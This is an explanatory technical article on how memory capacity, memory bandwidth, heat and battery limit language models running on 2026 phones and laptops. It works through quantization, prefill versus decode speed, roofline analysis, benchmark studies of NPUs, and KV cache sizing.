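# Memory, battery and heat as limits on AI models that run on phones and laptops

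## What does a phone or laptop do when it runs a language model?

A language model continues text by computing a likely next piece from the words so far, adding it to the text, and repeating until the answer is complete. Most people use models that run in data centres, where large computers receive a question over the internet and send back the answer. A local model runs on the user's own phone or computer. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *On-Device LLMs in 2026* lists four advantages of local models: they avoid the delay of a trip to a server, keep private data on the device, reduce the provider's spending on servers, and work without a connection. However, local models have to be small, and cloud models are still better at the hardest reasoning and long conversations.

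Many local models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download their parameters and run them. Phone makers also install models of their own.

### One request, from prompt to answer

A downloaded model is mostly a long list of numbers called parameters, or weights, which training adjusted until the model predicted text well. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 1.5 billion of them. A dense model uses all its parameters for each piece of text, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some.

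The size of the file depends on how many parameters there are and how many bits each one takes up. Developers commonly train and release models at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter. Quantization rounds each parameter to fit into fewer bits, usually 4 on phones and laptops. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the common formats also store a scale factor for each small group of parameters, which adjusts those values to suit the group. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes the loss of quality at 4 bits as minimal for models tuned to follow instructions.

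The arithmetic here uses a dense model with 8 billion parameters, running on an iPhone 18 Pro. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 32 billion bits, or 4 GB. Real files are somewhat larger because they also store scale factors, which this example ignores. At 16 bits per parameter, the same model would need 16 GB, more than the phone's entire working memory. That memory can deliver 76.8 GB per second to the processor.

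Now suppose the phone's owner pastes in a 750-word email and asks for a reply.

If the model is not already running, the phone first copies its 4 GB of parameters from flash storage into working memory. Tummalapalli and colleagues attached a neural-network processor to a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, and ran Qwen 2.5 1.5B on it. The first answer began after 11.9 seconds, most of it spent loading the model. Later answers began after 1.3 seconds because the model was already in memory.

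Next the software cuts the email into tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so the email comes to roughly 1,000 tokens. The software replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary, which has 151,936 entries for Qwen 2.5. The model turns each number into a list of values (1,536 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B) and passes these through a stack of layers (28 in the same model). Every layer multiplies the values by tables of parameters and mixes in information from earlier tokens. This multiplication is nearly all the computation involved in running a language model.

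The device has the whole email from the start, so it can run many of the email's tokens through the layers at once. This phase, called prefill, accounts for most of the wait before the first word of an answer appears.

During prefill, each layer also computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it uses the key to calculate how relevant the earlier token is, and the value contains the information the model takes from it. The device keeps both lists in working memory, in a store called the KV cache. Without the cache, it would have to process the whole text again for every new token. The cache grows with each token of the prompt and answer, and in a long conversation it can take up more memory than the model's parameters.

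At the end of prefill, the model gives every entry in the vocabulary a score. The software picks one as the first token of the reply, either the highest-scoring entry or a random draw that favours high scores. That token goes back in as input, and the layers run again to produce the second. This phase is called decode. It normally runs one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before it, and it stops when the model produces a special token that marks the end.

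A 150-word email reply is about 200 tokens, so the phone makes about 200 passes through the model's layers to write it. In each pass, it reads all 4 GB of parameters from working memory. The whole reply therefore requires moving about 800 GB from memory to the processor, which takes at least ten seconds at 76.8 GB per second.

The two phases run at very different speeds. In Tummalapalli and colleagues' test on the Raspberry Pi, the model processed a 258-token prompt in 1.29 seconds, about 200 tokens a second. It then took 82 seconds to write a 564-token answer, at 6.9 tokens a second, nearly thirty times slower. When a single speed is quoted for a local model, it is usually the speed of this second phase, decode.

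### The parts of the device

The main chip of a recent phone has three kinds of processor. The CPU is a general-purpose processor with a handful of fast cores, and it runs the operating system and the apps. The GPU, designed for graphics, performs many simple multiplications at the same time, which is also what a neural network needs. The NPU does little except neural-network arithmetic and uses less power for it than the other two. In its *Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 Mobile Platform*, Qualcomm calls the three Oryon, Adreno and Hexagon, and Apple calls its NPU the Neural Engine. These roles have begun to overlap. The A20 Pro chip in the iPhone 18 Pro has two Neural Engines, and according to TechSpot, Apple has also built small neural-network circuits into the CPU and GPU cores.

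A phone or laptop can run a language model on its CPU, GPU or neural processor, and the choice often depends on software. Tummalapalli and colleagues ran Qwen on the GPU of an iPhone 16 Pro and left its Neural Engine idle because MLX, the Apple framework they used, does not support it.

Working memory (RAM) holds what the device is currently using, including the operating system, open apps, the model's parameters and the KV cache. It loses its contents when the power goes off. Flash storage keeps its contents without power and is far larger, but it is much slower. The cheapest 13-inch MacBook Air has 16 GB of working memory and 512 GB of flash. A laptop can therefore store dozens of models but run only one or two at a time.

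On phones and many laptops, the CPU, GPU and NPU share a single pool of memory, which Apple and others call unified memory. Gaming laptops usually have separate memory for the GPU. The Acer Nitro V that Tummalapalli and colleagues tested has 16 GB for the CPU and 6 GB of fast graphics memory for its Nvidia RTX 4050 GPU. A model runs at full speed on this laptop only if it fits in the 6 GB. The 4 GB example would fit, with modest room for the KV cache, but a model of 16 billion parameters at 4 bits would not.

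That leaves the battery, which supplies the energy, and the case, which has to get rid of the heat.

### Two pairs of terms that are easy to confuse

Memory capacity is how many gigabytes working memory holds, and memory bandwidth is how many gigabytes per second can move between it and the processor. Laptops with the same capacity can have very different bandwidths. With 128 GB of memory, Apple's MacBook Pro with the M5 Max chip moves 614 GB per second, while laptops with Nvidia's new RTX Spark chip move 300, according to StorageReview's account of the launch. Both can hold the same models, but the Apple machine can feed parameters to its processor about twice as fast. Phones have much less bandwidth than either. Edge AI and Vision Alliance puts them at 50 to 90 GB per second, compared with 2,000 to 3,000 for the GPUs in data centres.

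Bandwidth is the width of the path to memory multiplied by the number of transfers per second. Notebookcheck's *Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5* lists a 64-bit (8-byte) path and a maximum bandwidth of 84.8 GB per second, which implies 10.6 billion transfers per second. Blackwood's *Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5* lists slower memory for the same chip, LPDDR5X-9600, a generation of the low-power memory (LPDDR) found in phones and many laptops. It makes 9.6 billion transfers per second, which at 8 bytes each is 76.8 GB per second, the figure used for the example phone. heise online's *Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5* also gives the faster speed, so the example figure is a little low for a flagship phone with this chip.

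Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, and it is measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second. The energy in a battery can be measured in watt-hours. One watt-hour is the energy that one watt delivers in an hour, or 3,600 joules. Phone makers tend to quote milliamp-hours, which measure electric charge; multiplying by the battery's voltage gives the energy. The iPhone 18 Pro's battery holds 4,056 milliamp-hours, according to Notebookcheck. At 3.85 volts, a typical value for a phone, that is about 15.6 watt-hours, or 56,000 joules.

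A phone's power draw depends heavily on what it is doing. Tummalapalli and colleagues put an iPhone 16 Pro's draw at about 0.6 watts when idle and about 10 watts at its maximum, and a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra's at 0.8 and 12 watts. A 15.6 watt-hour battery lasts 26 hours at 0.6 watts and just over an hour and a half at 10 watts.

Almost all of that electricity becomes heat, so power matters as well as total energy. A phone running at 10 watts warms up until its surface sheds heat as fast as the chip produces it, or until the software slows the processor, which is called thermal throttling. A device's sustained power is the most it can give off indefinitely without getting too hot, and this can be well below its maximum power. Batteries can also limit power. The Acer's GPU can draw up to 75 watts, but on battery it settled at about 34.

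### The four limits

Memory capacity limits the size of the model, because the parameters and the KV cache must share memory with the operating system and apps, which often leave less than 4 GB free on a phone. The processor or the memory bandwidth, whichever is slower in each phase, limits how fast the model answers. Heat limits how long the device can sustain that speed, and battery energy limits how much the model can do on one charge.

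### Devices in late 2026

| Device | Working memory | Bandwidth | Battery | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older phone: iPhone 16 Pro (2024) | 8 GB | – | – | No fan |
| Premium phone: iPhone 18 Pro | 12 GB | – | 4,056 mAh (about 15.6 Wh) | Vapor chamber, no fan |
| Premium Android phone: Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 | Up to 24 GB | Up to 84.8 GB/s | Varies by maker | Varies by maker |
| Thin laptop: 13-inch MacBook Air, M5 | 16 GB (up to 32) | 153 GB/s | 53.8 Wh | No fan |
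| Large-memory laptop: 16-inch MacBook Pro, M5 Max | 36 to 128 GB | 460 or 614 GB/s | 99.6 Wh | Fans |
| Gaming laptop: Nvidia RTX Spark | Up to 128 GB | 300 GB/s | Varies by maker | Fans |

Apple's phones are hard to compare because Apple does not advertise their working memory or memory bandwidth, and it describes their batteries in hours of video. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro* (2026) takes its 12 GB figure from Xcode, Apple's tool for app developers. The older phone, a 2024 flagship, stands in for a standard model because Apple launched none in September 2026. Siddiqui (2026), in *iPhone 18 Pro series is here with a feature Android flagships abandoned*, reports leaks that point to a March 2027 launch for the iPhone 18. The 2024 phone is an imperfect substitute, but it has 8 GB, and many phones in use also have less memory than the newest ones.

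The vapor chamber in the iPhone 18 Pro is a flat sealed container of fluid, which evaporates next to the chip and condenses elsewhere, spreading the heat over more of the case. Apple (2026) says the chamber and the A20 Pro chip give the phone the highest sustained performance of any iPhone. The heat still has to leave through the same small surface, however. The MacBook Air also has no fan (iClarified, *Apple Introduces New MacBook Air With M5 Chip*, 2026), but its surface is much larger.

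The figures for the thin laptop come from Apple's page *MacBook Air (13-inch, M5)*, and those for the large one come from its page *MacBook Pro (16-inch, M5 Pro or M5 Max)*. Only the M5 Max with 40 GPU cores has the highest bandwidth, and it is also the only version of that chip available with more than 36 GB of memory. People who buy a MacBook Pro with a large memory therefore also get high bandwidth, at a correspondingly high price.

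The newest chip, Nvidia's RTX Spark, gives the CPU and GPU one shared pool of memory, unlike the usual gaming laptop. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Officially Enters PC Market* lists its design power as 45 to 80 watts, several times what a phone can draw. Nvidia expected the first machines to ship in October 2026, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA RTX Spark Devices Start Shipping in October 2026*.

On 22 September Qualcomm announced two successors to its phone chip, the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 6 and an "Extreme" version. *The Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6 is a giant upgrade* (Simons, 2026) describes them as the first mobile chips with CPUs running at 5 GHz. On 27 October Apple replaced the cheapest MacBook Pro with one built on the M6 chip, which starts at $1,999 with 16 GB of memory (Tsai, 2026, *MacBook Pro (M6, 2026)*). Its CPU and GPU are new, but the 16 GB version still moves data to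 and from memory at 153 GB per second, the same as the M5 MacBook Air. The more expensive 24 and 32 GB versions reach 170 GB per second, according to Apple's *MacBook Pro Technical Specifications*.

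## Does the processor or the memory set the speed?

On phones and laptops, memory usually sets the speed while the model writes its answer, because moving the parameters from memory takes longer than the arithmetic. While the model reads a long prompt, the arithmetic usually takes longer, so the processor sets the speed.

### The time for one token

Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RooflineBench*, give a formula for each of the two times. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, so:

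- compute time = 2 × parameters ÷ peak operations per second
- memory time = bytes per parameter × parameters ÷ memory bandwidth

A well-written program fetches the next parameters while the processor is still multiplying the previous ones, so the slower of the two steps sets the speed.

The 8-billion-parameter example needs 16 billion operations per token. In *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured the NPU of a Xiaomi 15, a 2024 flagship phone, at about 16 trillion 8-bit operations per second, fast enough to finish the arithmetic for one token in 1 millisecond. Moving the model's 4 GB at 76.8 GB per second takes 52 milliseconds. Memory therefore limits the phone to about 19 tokens per second (76.8 ÷ 4). At that speed, the NPU performs 0.3 trillion operations per second, about 2% of what it can do.

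The number of parameters appears in both formulas, so it cancels out when one time is divided by the other. A smaller model runs faster, but memory remains the limit. The number of bits per parameter does change the ratio. At 16 bits, the example model would need 208 milliseconds of memory time per token, while the arithmetic would still take 1 millisecond.

Memory companies use the same calculation. Semiconductor Engineering's *LPDDR Memory Is Key For On-Device AI Performance*, which promotes Rambus's memory controllers, gives 19 tokens per second for a 4-bit, 7-billion-parameter model with 68 GB per second of bandwidth, and 21 with 76.8 GB per second. Next-generation LPDDR6 memory would raise the maximum speed in proportion to its bandwidth. Chips that do some of the arithmetic inside the memory might also raise it.

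Processors also have small, fast memories called caches. On the Xiaomi 15, Cai and colleagues found that the CPU reads from its cache at 480 to 536 GB per second, about nine times as fast as from working memory. The cache helps little with decoding. It holds about 12 MB, and the model uses each parameter once per token, as Li, Qi and Chen (2026) point out in *When NPUs Are Not Always Faster*. By the time the processor needs a parameter again, the rest of the model has replaced it in the cache. The GPU in the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 has 18 MB of dedicated fast memory, according to All About Circuits, less than half a percent of the size of the example model. The next Snapdragon gives its NPU and GPU more of this memory, as La Rocco reported in *Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 6*, but it would need hundreds of times more to hold the parameters.

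The KV cache adds to the traffic because the device rereads it for every new token. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) lists the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight Meta model the same size as the example. With those dimensions, each earlier token takes up about 131 KB of cache at 16 bits per value. After 4,000 tokens, the phone must move 4.5 GB for each new token, and the ceiling falls from 19 to 17 tokens per second.

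### Operational intensity and the roofline

The number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves is its operational intensity. For decoding it is 2 divided by the bytes per parameter, which comes to 1 operation per byte at 16 bits and 4 at 4 bits. The roofline model, a standard tool in computer engineering, uses this number to predict the highest speed a device can reach:

highest speed = the smaller of (peak operations per second) and (operational intensity × bandwidth)

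A device's maximum speed, plotted against operational intensity, is a line that slopes upward and then turns flat. It turns flat at the ridge, where operational intensity equals the device's peak operations per second divided by its memory bandwidth. Memory limits the speed of programs to the left of the ridge, and the processor limits those to the right.

Bi and colleagues measured the ridge of Apple's M1 Pro, a laptop chip from 2021, at 35.8 operations per byte. Decoding at 4 bits performs about 4 operations per byte, so it can use at most 11% of the chip's computing power. The measured ridge is higher than the 25.4 implied by Apple's specifications because the chip's memory bandwidth fell further short of its specification than its computing speed did.

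Ridges vary widely between devices, but all of them are well above 4. Bi and colleagues calculate from specifications 38 operations per byte for the Nvidia RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card, 37 for a gaming laptop's RTX 3070 Ti and 9 for the Raspberry Pi 5. Dividing the Xiaomi's 16 trillion operations per second by the example phone's 76.8 GB per second gives about 210 for a phone NPU. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) gives almost the same figure, 214, for the H100, a data-centre GPU. The H100 has about fifty times the phone's computing speed and bandwidth, although the two peak computing speeds are for different number formats.

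### Why a long prompt reverses the result

During prefill, the device reads the parameters only once for a whole batch of tokens, so the operational intensity grows in proportion to the batch. At 4 bits it is about 4 operations per byte for one token, 40 for ten and 400 for a hundred. A batch of 9 tokens reaches the ridge of the M1 Pro, and a batch of about 53 reaches the ridge of the phone's NPU. In larger batches, the processor is the limit. Speculative decoding relies on the same effect while generating text, by having the model check several guessed tokens in one pass.

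A 3,000-word report pasted into the phone is about 4,000 tokens. Reading it requires 64 trillion operations, which would take the NPU 4 seconds at its peak speed. Moving the parameters would take a twentieth of a second if the whole report went through in one batch. Software usually splits a prompt into smaller batches, such as the 128 tokens that Li and colleagues used. The phone then reads the parameters from memory 32 times, which takes 1.7 seconds, still less than the arithmetic. The Xiaomi's GPU, which Cai and colleagues measured at 4.2 trillion 16-bit operations per second, would need at least 15 seconds for the same report.

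Bi and colleagues ran four kinds of request on the M1 Pro, combining short and long prompts with short and long answers. Requests with a long prompt and a short answer came closest to the ridge, while those with a short prompt and a long answer stayed far to its left. Using fewer bits per parameter sped up the short-prompt, long-answer requests a great deal and the long-prompt, short-answer requests much less, as the formula predicts.

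Bi and colleagues attribute the result for long prompts to extra arithmetic while the model writes. This is hard to reconcile with their remark that reading the KV cache lowers operational intensity. A more likely explanation is that their timings include the time spent reading the prompt.

### Measurements on phones

Cai and colleagues tested five software frameworks on the CPU, GPU and NPU of four Android phones, using five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters at 4 bits. They cooled the phones before each test so that heat would not slow them. The table shows some of their measurements on a OnePlus 15, which has the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 chip. The CPU and GPU ran llama.cpp, a popular open-source program, and the NPU ran GENIE, Qualcomm's software. The fourth column gives times for 4,000 tokens, assuming the same speed as they measured on 256-token prompts.

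| Model | Processor | Reading (tokens/s) | Time to read 4,000 tokens | Writing (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | CPU | 300 | 13 s | 56 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | GPU | 755 | 5 s | 50 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | NPU | 1,464 | 3 s | 23 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | CPU | 59 | 68 s | 14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GPU | 172 | 23 s | 12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | NPU | 1,411 | 3 s | 17 |

The NPU reads the 7B model's prompt (prefill) 24 times as fast as the CPU. All three processors write the output (decode) at nearly the same speed because they share the same memory. Across the study, NPUs were usually fastest at prefill and CPUs were usually fastest at decode, with GPUs close behind. The NPU also tended to use more energy per token written.

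The compute formula predicts prefill speed surprisingly well. It gives about 1,060 tokens per second for the Xiaomi 15's NPU running Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 7.6 billion parameters, and Cai and colleagues measured 1,021. Some of this agreement must be luck, because they measured the NPU's peak speed with 8-bit numbers, while the model's intermediate values had 16 bits.

NPUs lose their advantage in decode for several reasons. Ordinary reads from working memory reached only 39.7 GB per second on the Xiaomi's NPU, compared with 57 to 60 on its CPU and GPU. The CPU also hands work to the NPU in small pieces, about 533 for each token, and each handover takes 20 to 30 millionths of a second, which can add more than 10 milliseconds to a token. NPU software also usually fixes the maximum length of the text in advance, so the NPU does the work for a long text even when the conversation is short. Its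 decode speed fell by 20 to 24% when Cai and colleagues raised the maximum from 16 to 4,096 tokens.

The handovers take about as long for a large model as for a small one, so they matter less for a large one. This may partly explain why the NPU was fastest at decode with Qwen 2.5 7B, an exception to the general pattern. The number format also helped, because GENIE stored the 7B model's intermediate values as 16-bit integers, which the NPU handles faster than 16-bit floating-point numbers. In tests with two Llama models, switching to these integers more than doubled the speed of both phases.

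However, rounding the intermediate values makes the model worse at predicting text. Cai and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 16.3 on the NPU and 13.6 on the CPU. The fastest 7B results in the table therefore come from a somewhat worse model.

### How much depends on software

The same NPU can be ten times slower with different software. On the OnePlus 15, GENIE read the prompt for Qwen 2.5 1.5B at 1,464 tokens per second. MNN, a framework from Alibaba, reached 701, and llama.cpp reached 115. An NPU has a matrix unit for large multiplications and a slower vector unit. Cai and colleagues found that llama.cpp used only the vector unit, which is 24 times slower for 16-bit arithmetic. MNN used the matrix unit, but it ran part of each layer on the CPU and lost time passing data between the CPU and the NPU.

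Li and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about which processor suits which phase. They used llama.cpp to run four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on a phone with the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3, a 2023 chip. The CPU did the main multiplications of prefill 1.27 to 1.62 times as fast as the NPU, but in decode the NPU was 1.05 to 1.2 times as fast as the CPU.

The prefill result fits Cai and colleagues' finding that llama.cpp's NPU code leaves the matrix unit idle. The decode results are harder to reconcile. Cai and colleagues tested the same chip with the same program, and Llama 3.2 3B ran at 17 tokens per second on the CPU and only 4 on the NPU. The two teams used different versions and settings, which may explain why their results differ. The disagreement is a reason to distrust general claims about which processor is best for decode.

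An earlier study, *Understanding Large Language Models in Your Pockets* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024), also found that decode speed depends on memory and prefill speed on software. It tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model at 4 bits on seven phones and tablets. Decode speed varied little among the best devices. In prefill, the software used only 5 to 20% of the arithmetic units in the mobile GPUs. Better software can therefore speed up prefill a great deal on existing phones, but decode much less.

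### How close devices come to the memory ceiling

If memory alone set the speed of decode, ten times the bandwidth would give ten times the speed. Chen tested this on four Nvidia data-centre GPUs, with bandwidths from 300 GB per second (the L4) to 3,350 (the H100). Each GPU ran models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at 16 bits for one user at a time, as a phone does. Chen then compared each GPU's speed with the maximum its bandwidth allows. On Qwen 2.5 7B with about 2,000 tokens of text, the L4 reached 81% of that maximum, the L40S 72%, the A100 31% and the H100 27%.

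Chen's explanation is that the CPU takes about 30 millionths of a second to launch each small piece of work on the GPU. On the L4, a typical piece runs for about 200 millionths of a second, so the launch time hardly matters. On the H100, it runs for about 10 millionths of a second, so the GPU spends much of its time waiting for instructions.

To test this, Chen used CUDA Graphs, an Nvidia feature that records a sequence of launches and replays it in one go. Chen decided beforehand to reject the explanation if the H100 gained less than about 15% or the L4 gained more. The H100 became 26% faster and the L4 3% faster.

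Recording the launches with CUDA Graphs cut the H100's time per token by 3 milliseconds, to 11.8. Its bandwidth would allow about 4.6, so launches account for only part of the original gap of roughly 10 milliseconds. Chen's experiment does not explain the rest.

Phones and laptops have less bandwidth than the L4, so these overheads should slow them relatively little, provided that the software launches work efficiently. Measurements on the Xiaomi 15 support this. Its CPU can read about 60 GB per second from memory, which would allow almost 16 tokens per second with Qwen 2.5 7B. With llama.cpp it reached 13 tokens per second, more than 80% of that limit.

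The CPU's real bandwidth is also well below the 76.8 GB per second in the running example. At 60 GB per second, the example phone could write at most 15 tokens per second. In *Inference in the Shadows*, Xin, Shi and colleagues (2026) timed Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits, a model very close to the example, on the NPU of a OnePlus 13 while other apps were running. It read 512 tokens in about 1 second, then wrote 128 tokens at about 12.5 per second, two thirds of the theoretical maximum of 19.

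Quantizing a model from 16 bits to 4 should cut the memory time by a factor of four, but some software achieves almost none of this speedup. Chen ran Qwen 2.5 7B on the L4 with three programs that store the parameters in about 4 bits. Each token took 62 milliseconds at 16 bits, 59 with bitsandbytes, 45 with AutoAWQ and 17 with ExLlamaV2. The memory bandwidth would have allowed 13 milliseconds at about 4 bits.

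Chen traces the difference to the code that does the multiplication, so a small file does not guarantee a fast model. Bitsandbytes converts the parameters back to 16 bits before multiplying them, so it saves memory but very little time. AutoAWQ's code suits an older generation of Nvidia GPUs, while ExLlamaV2's suits the generation that includes the L4.

Speed also falls further below the ceiling as the text grows. With Mistral 7B and about 16,000 tokens of text, even the L4 reached only 35% of its ceiling, although Chen's ceiling already includes the time to read the KV cache.

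### What advertised speeds leave out

Chip makers advertise NPUs in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second, usually for 8-bit numbers. Qualcomm's Snapdragon X2 Elite laptop chip has an NPU of about 80 TOPS, according to TWIML's *Snapdragon Summit 2025 performance gains meet ecosystem momentum*. With that NPU, the example phone would do the arithmetic for one token in 0.2 milliseconds instead of 1. The memory would still take 52 milliseconds, so the model would write no faster.

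TOPS matter more for prefill. Qualcomm (2025) says that the NPU in the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 is 37% faster than the one before it. A 37% speedup would cut the example's time to read 4,000 tokens from 4 seconds to about 3. Software can still cancel this gain, because leaving the matrix unit idle reduces speed by far more than 37%.

Claims in tokens per second mean little without the name of the model. All About Circuits reports that the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 reaches up to 220 tokens per second, and TWIML gives the same figure for the X2 Elite, a laptop chip. Neither source names the model or specifies whether the figure is for reading the prompt or writing the response.

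By the memory formula, the example model would need 880 GB per second of bandwidth to reach the phone figure of 220 tokens per second. The phone chip's maximum is 84.8 GB per second, less than a tenth of that, which allows 0.39 GB of parameters per token at 220 tokens per second. That is a model of about 0.8 billion parameters at 4 bits, or 1.5 billion at 2 bits, a format the chip's NPU supports. The phone figure may therefore describe a very small model, a method such as speculative decoding, or the speed of prefill.

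Qualcomm says its newest phone NPU can run mixture-of-experts models with up to 30 billion parameters, as Mehta (2026) reports in *Qualcomm's next Snapdragon flagship chip wants your AI agents to stay on-device*. A dense model of that size would take up 15 GB at 4 bits per parameter, and the example phone could generate only about 5 tokens per second with it. A mixture-of-experts model reads only its active parameters for each token. With 3 billion active parameters, for example, the ceiling would be 51 tokens per second. The speed therefore depends on the number of active parameters, which Mehta's report does not give.

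### Sharing memory with other apps

The calculations so far assume that the model can use all of the phone's bandwidth, but the app on the screen needs the same memory. Xin and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B in the background on a OnePlus 13 while a script swiped through 25 popular apps, one at a time. With the model running, the share of frames that stuttered rose by 153% across the apps, and in the chat app Discord it rose to nearly 18 times its usual level.

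The model read prompts only 1% more slowly and wrote answers 1.6% more slowly. But CPU and GPU scores on standard benchmarks fell by 37 to 50%, which left a flagship phone performing like one from two or three years earlier.

Xin and colleagues checked whether the processors were overloaded, whether the model was filling their caches and whether the phone was overheating. None of these explained the stutter. But the CPU spent 3.8 times as long waiting for memory, which suggests competition for bandwidth.

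The NPU wins this competition for memory bandwidth because chip designers give its traffic high priority to avoid delays in tasks such as video recording. When a phone records 4K video at 60 frames per second, its image processors have less than 17 milliseconds for each frame, and any delay means a lost frame. A language model that runs on the NPU gets the same priority, even when it is only summarizing notifications in the background. On the Snapdragon chip that Xin and colleagues tested, the operating system can limit the CPU's bandwidth but not the NPU's. They found similar arrangements in the public source code for MediaTek and Samsung chips.

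A remedy called Sereno uses speculative decoding to break the model's work into short steps. A small draft model guesses the next tokens, and the software can drop the guesses and release the memory whenever an app needs it. Compared with the usual way of running the model on the NPU, Sereno reduced stutter by 58.5% on average and made the model 26% faster. The draft model uses an extra 0.86 GB of memory.

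The 153% figure comes from a test in which the model ran continuously, which is harsher than most everyday use. Xin and colleagues also ran the model in 10-second bursts, each followed by 40 seconds of rest, with lighter apps on the screen. About 1.6% of frames stuttered in this test without Sereno, and about 0.7% with it. Short background tasks are therefore unlikely to bother most people, but a long one could make the phone noticeably less smooth while the model kept nearly all its speed.

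## How large a model fits in the memory people have?

A phone with 12 GB of working memory can hold the 8-billion-parameter example plus about 27,000 tokens of text. A phone with 8 GB usually cannot hold the model, and the average phone sold in December 2025 had 8.4 GB. Most people's phones are therefore limited to smaller models. A shortage of memory chips in 2026 has made it expensive for manufacturers to add more memory.

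### The memory budget

While a model runs, working memory holds its parameters, the KV cache, working buffers (scratch space for calculations), the operating system and other open apps.

The memory needed for parameters is the easiest to predict, at 4 GB for the example. A mixture-of-experts model needs as much as a dense model with the same number of parameters, because the active parameters change from token to token and the rest must stay available. A mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters therefore needs 15 GB, unless the software leaves part of it in flash storage.

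Memory use by the operating system and apps is the hardest to predict, because it depends on what the owner has open. The calculations below roughly assume 4 GB on a phone and 6 GB on a laptop, where a browser with many open tabs can fill several gigabytes. An error of 1 GB in either figure changes what fits by 2 billion parameters at 4 bits, or by about 7,600 tokens of the example's KV cache.

### How the KV cache grows

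Each layer splits the work of computing keys and values among several heads, which run in parallel and can each pick out a different kind of relationship between tokens. Each key-value head stores one short list of numbers for the key and another for the value. The size of the cache follows from this:

cache per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per list × bytes per number

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 8 key-value heads each. For every token, each head stores a key and a value, which are lists of 128 numbers. That makes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers per token, or 131,072 bytes at 16 bits per number.

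The table shows the total for texts of different lengths. The last column divides the example phone's 76.8 GB per second by that total.

| Text | Tokens | KV cache | Cache plus parameters | Highest writing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 750-word email and its reply | 1,200 | 0.2 GB | 4.2 GB | 18 tokens/s |
| A 3,000-word report | 4,000 | 0.5 GB | 4.5 GB | 17 tokens/s |
| About 25,000 words | 32,768 | 4.3 GB | 8.3 GB | 9 tokens/s |
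| The longest text the model accepts, about 98,000 words | 131,072 | 17.2 GB | 21.2 GB | 4 tokens/s |

The cache hardly matters for short requests, but at 32,768 tokens it is larger than the parameters, and the phone generates text at half its original speed. Many programs also reserve space for the longest conversation they allow as soon as the model loads, so a high limit uses up memory even if the conversation stays short.

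The formula does not include the number of parameters, and models of similar size can have very different caches. Qwen 2.5 7B has 28 layers, each with 4 key-value heads of 128 numbers. Its cache takes 57 KB per token, less than half as much as Llama 3.1 8B's.

### What fits on phones and laptops

The working buffers hold intermediate results. The largest can be the grid of relevance scores that each layer computes during prefill. With a batch of 128 tokens, 32,768 earlier tokens and the 32 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, that grid takes up about 270 MB at 16 bits per score. Programs that calculate it in strips need much less memory. The table allows 0.5 GB for all the buffers. Speculative decoding would add a second, smaller model, which took 0.86 GB in Xin and colleagues' Sereno.

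| Device | Free for the model | Left after parameters and buffers | Text that fits, 16-bit cache | Text that fits, 8-bit cache | Largest dense 4-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB phone | 4 GB | None | – | – | 6 billion |
| 12 GB phone | 8 GB | 3.5 GB | 27,000 tokens | 53,000 tokens | 14 billion |
| 16 GB phone | 12 GB | 7.5 GB | 57,000 tokens | 114,000 tokens | 22 billion |
| 16 GB laptop | 10 GB | 5.5 GB | 42,000 tokens | 84,000 tokens | 18 billion |

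The middle columns are for the 8-billion-parameter example. The last column gives the largest model that would fit with only 0.5 GB of cache, enough for a few thousand tokens.

The 8 GB phone is about half a gigabyte short before the conversation starts. Memory chips come in binary gigabytes, which are 7% larger than the decimal ones in the table, but the extra memory would leave room for only about 700 tokens, and the scale factors in a real 4-bit file would use that up. The owner could close other apps to free memory, but running a model of 3 or 4 billion parameters is more realistic.

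A 12 GB phone has room for an ordinary conversation but not for a 32,768-token document, which would need 8.8 GB in total. The 16 GB laptop can hold the same document with about 1 GB to spare.

The largest models in the last column would also be slow. A 22-billion-parameter dense model takes up 11 GB, so a phone with a memory bandwidth of 76.8 GB per second could run it at 7 tokens per second at most. The MacBook Air, with twice the bandwidth, could run an 18-billion-parameter model at up to 17 tokens per second. On phones, memory beyond 12 GB is less useful for a larger dense model than for longer texts, mixture-of-experts models, or keeping other apps open.

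### Smaller caches

Software can quantize the cache as well as the parameters. At 8 bits per number, the cache for 32,768 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B takes up 2.1 GB instead of 4.3 GB, and at 4 bits it takes up 1.1 GB. The long document then fits on the 12 GB phone. The maximum speed also rises, from 9 tokens per second to 12 with an 8-bit cache and 15 with a 4-bit one. As with the parameters, rounding loses some accuracy, more at 4 bits than at 8.

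Heads can also share keys and values. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads that calculate relevance, but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four heads use each set. If every head had its own, the cache would be 524 KB per token, and a 32,768-token document would need 17 GB. Some models also share keys and values between neighbouring layers, which halves the cache if every pair of layers does it.

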